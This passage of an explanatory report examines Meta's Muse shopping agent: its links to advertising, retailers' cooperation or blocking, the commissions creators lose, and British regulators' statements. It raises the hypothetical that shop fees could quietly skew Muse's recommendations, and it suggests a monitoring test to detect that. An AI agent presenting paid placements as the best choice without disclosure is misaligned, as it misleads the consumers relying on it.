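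Muse is tied to Meta's advertising business even though it carries no advertisements. PYMNTS's *Meta Puts All Its AI Eggs in the Muse Basket* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg is betting on Muse to drive advertising as well as commerce. If people can send Muse a shoe advertisement from their Instagram feed and have it buy the shoes within a minute, the advertisement could lead to more sales and Meta could charge more for it.

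There is no public evidence that fees, advertising or partnerships have changed what Muse recommends. That means little so far, because nobody seems to have checked systematically and the fees are new or still to come. The mistakes that reviewers reported, such as the expired discount, look like ordinary errors, and an out-of-date price doesn't obviously benefit Meta. A researcher could send Muse the same 50 product requests every month and record how often it recommends the cheapest suitable offer. If that share fell once shops began to pay, and fell most for vague requests, it would suggest that the payments were influencing recommendations.

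### Shops that cooperate and shops that refuse

With Muse, Meta has become the third large company, after Google and Microsoft, to send AI agents to shop at online stores, according to PPC Land. Whether a shop benefits depends on which customers the agent brings.

A shop that makes $15 after costs on a $100 sale would keep $10 if Meta charged a 5% fee. If the buyer would never have found the shop without Muse, the shop is $10 better off. If a regular customer uses Muse instead of visiting the shop's website, the shop is $5 worse off and loses the chance to show that customer anything else.

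Some retailers have chosen to cooperate. Ingham reported on 9 November that Meta was preparing to launch Muse in Britain with retail deals. A partnership that gives Muse live prices and stock would prevent mistakes like the expired discount. But it could also put a partner's shoes at the top of every comparison because Muse has the most reliable price data for them. Users would want to know which shops are partners, and whether those shops pay for anything beyond the connection.

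Amazon, by contrast, has reportedly blocked Muse. The MBI Deep Dives reviewer got as far as paying for deodorant there, so the block either came later or was incomplete. Amazon has a commercial reason to keep agents out. It sells advertising in its search results, and when an agent picks a deodorant for someone, other brands have no chance to attract that person's attention.

A comparison that leaves out Amazon may miss the lowest price, and Muse should tell shoppers when Amazon is missing. Otherwise they could easily read "the best price I found" as "the best price", and a gap that Amazon created would look like favouritism by Meta.

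Shops also worry about depending on whoever runs the agent. Insurance News' *AI agents to be ‘powerful gatekeepers’* covers a report by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial services in Britain. The FCA expects agents could influence what consumers see, which products they compare and how the choices look to them. The report is about products such as insurance, but a shoe shop that Muse never mentions has much the same problem as an insurer left out by an agent.

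### What happens to the creator's reel

Creators supply the material for the itineraries, shopping lists and outfit ideas that Muse makes on Instagram. Whether this helps creators depends on how they earn money.

Creators who post reels to sell something, such as a potter, a café owner or a guide who runs food tours in Lisbon, could benefit. Someone might save the guide's reel and do nothing with it for a year, until Muse adds her tour to their plan for Saturday with a time and a price.

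A cook who earns money from advertisements on her recipe website could lose income. People still have to see her reel on Instagram before they save it, but they have less reason to visit her website for the quantities if Muse has already put the ingredients on a shopping list.

Creators who earn commission are the most at risk of losing income. Many post a special link to a product and receive a share of each sale made through it. Suppose the creator in the shoe example gets 8%. If the user buys the $120 shoes through her link, she earns $9.60. If the user forwards her post to Muse, and Muse buys the shoes without the link, she earns nothing, even though her post led to the sale. Meta would earn $6 from that sale if it charged a 5% fee.

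Meta could fix much of this by having Muse name the creator beside each item, link back to the reel and keep any commission link intact. Meta's September launch text doesn't mention credit, links or payment for creators, and neither does Сизов's account of the November announcement. Muse may well show the source of a recipe in practice, but Meta has published no commitment to creators on this.

Without one, some creators will probably change what they post. A cook who wants Muse to get her recipe right would put the quantities and servings in the caption, which also helps people who don't use Muse. A cook who needs visits to her website might leave out the amount of lentils on purpose. If many cooks did that, Muse's shopping lists would get worse.

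Instagram's advice to creators covers how they can use Muse themselves, which doesn't help the cook whose readers have stopped visiting. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram chief shares Muse tips for social media managers*, reports that Mosseri recommended it for coming up with ideas and discovering trends. This could save creators some time, but those who all ask the same agent what is popular may end up making similar reels. In September, Hutchinson (2026), in *How can Instagram creators use Muse AI agents?*, had also seen several possible uses but thought that building trust would be a hurdle.

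### What the British regulators said

On 24 November, the day Muse launched in Britain, three British regulators, including the ICO, published statements about Muse and personal agents in general. The statements don't cover the Instagram chat, which wasn't among the features offered there.

In a statement that names Muse, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA, 2026) wrote that ordinary consumer protection law applies to personal agents. What a company tells people about an agent must be clear, match how the agent behaves and include all key information. The CMA also noted that suppliers will always know far more than their customers about an agent's limits and risks, and made suppliers responsible for acting on those risks.

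The statement doesn't discuss commissions. But if Meta took a fee from a shop and Muse presented that shop's shoes as simply the best choice, the fee would probably count as key information. This is an inference from the general rule, and the CMA may take a different view in a real case.

Meta had told the CMA about its plans only several weeks earlier. After discussions with the CMA, Meta changed its terms and conditions to make them fairer to consumers. The CMA didn't list the changes, but it wrote that terms should contain no surprises about "where responsibility lies if something goes wrong". This is relevant to Muse because Meta's terms have held users responsible for what the agent does.

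The CMA hasn't approved Muse. It is still talking to Meta, plans to review closely how Muse works in practice, and says it will act if it has concerns. It has set up a form where people can report their experiences with Muse and other agents. It suggests that users check their settings regularly and perhaps start slowly.

The CMA, the FCA, the ICO and the communications regulator, Ofcom, had already written to ministers on 16 November about personal agents. *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes their complaint that engagement by companies "has not been consistently early or open". The quoted passage doesn't name the companies, so it isn't a finding about Meta.

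The FCA addressed its page *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) to financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. The News International's *Meta’s Muse launch in Britain puts AI agents under UK regulatory spotlight* (2026) links the FCA's warning to Muse because the warning came right after Meta announced the British launch. The FCA's concern extends beyond Muse, and the regulator had not announced that Meta needs a licence for the agent.

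Whether a company needs a licence depends on what its agent does. According to Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, the FCA distinguishes agents that only give information from those that move money, arrange loans or make investment decisions. A company can't avoid the rules by calling itself a technology provider. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, lists payment services, financial promotions, credit broking and financial advice among the activities that may need authorisation.

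Albu adds that the FCA wants banks and other financial firms to consider whether to accept payments ordered by an agent, and who would be liable for them. So even if Meta makes no mistakes, a British bank might refuse a payment that Muse makes for a customer.

Most of what the Instagram chat does, such as sorting recipes into folders, would be well outside what the FCA regulates. But Instagram has plenty of reels about investments and credit cards. If Meta brought the chat to Britain, and somebody forwarded one of those reels and asked Muse to open the account it recommends, Meta would have to work out whether Muse was explaining a post, promoting a financial product or arranging credit.
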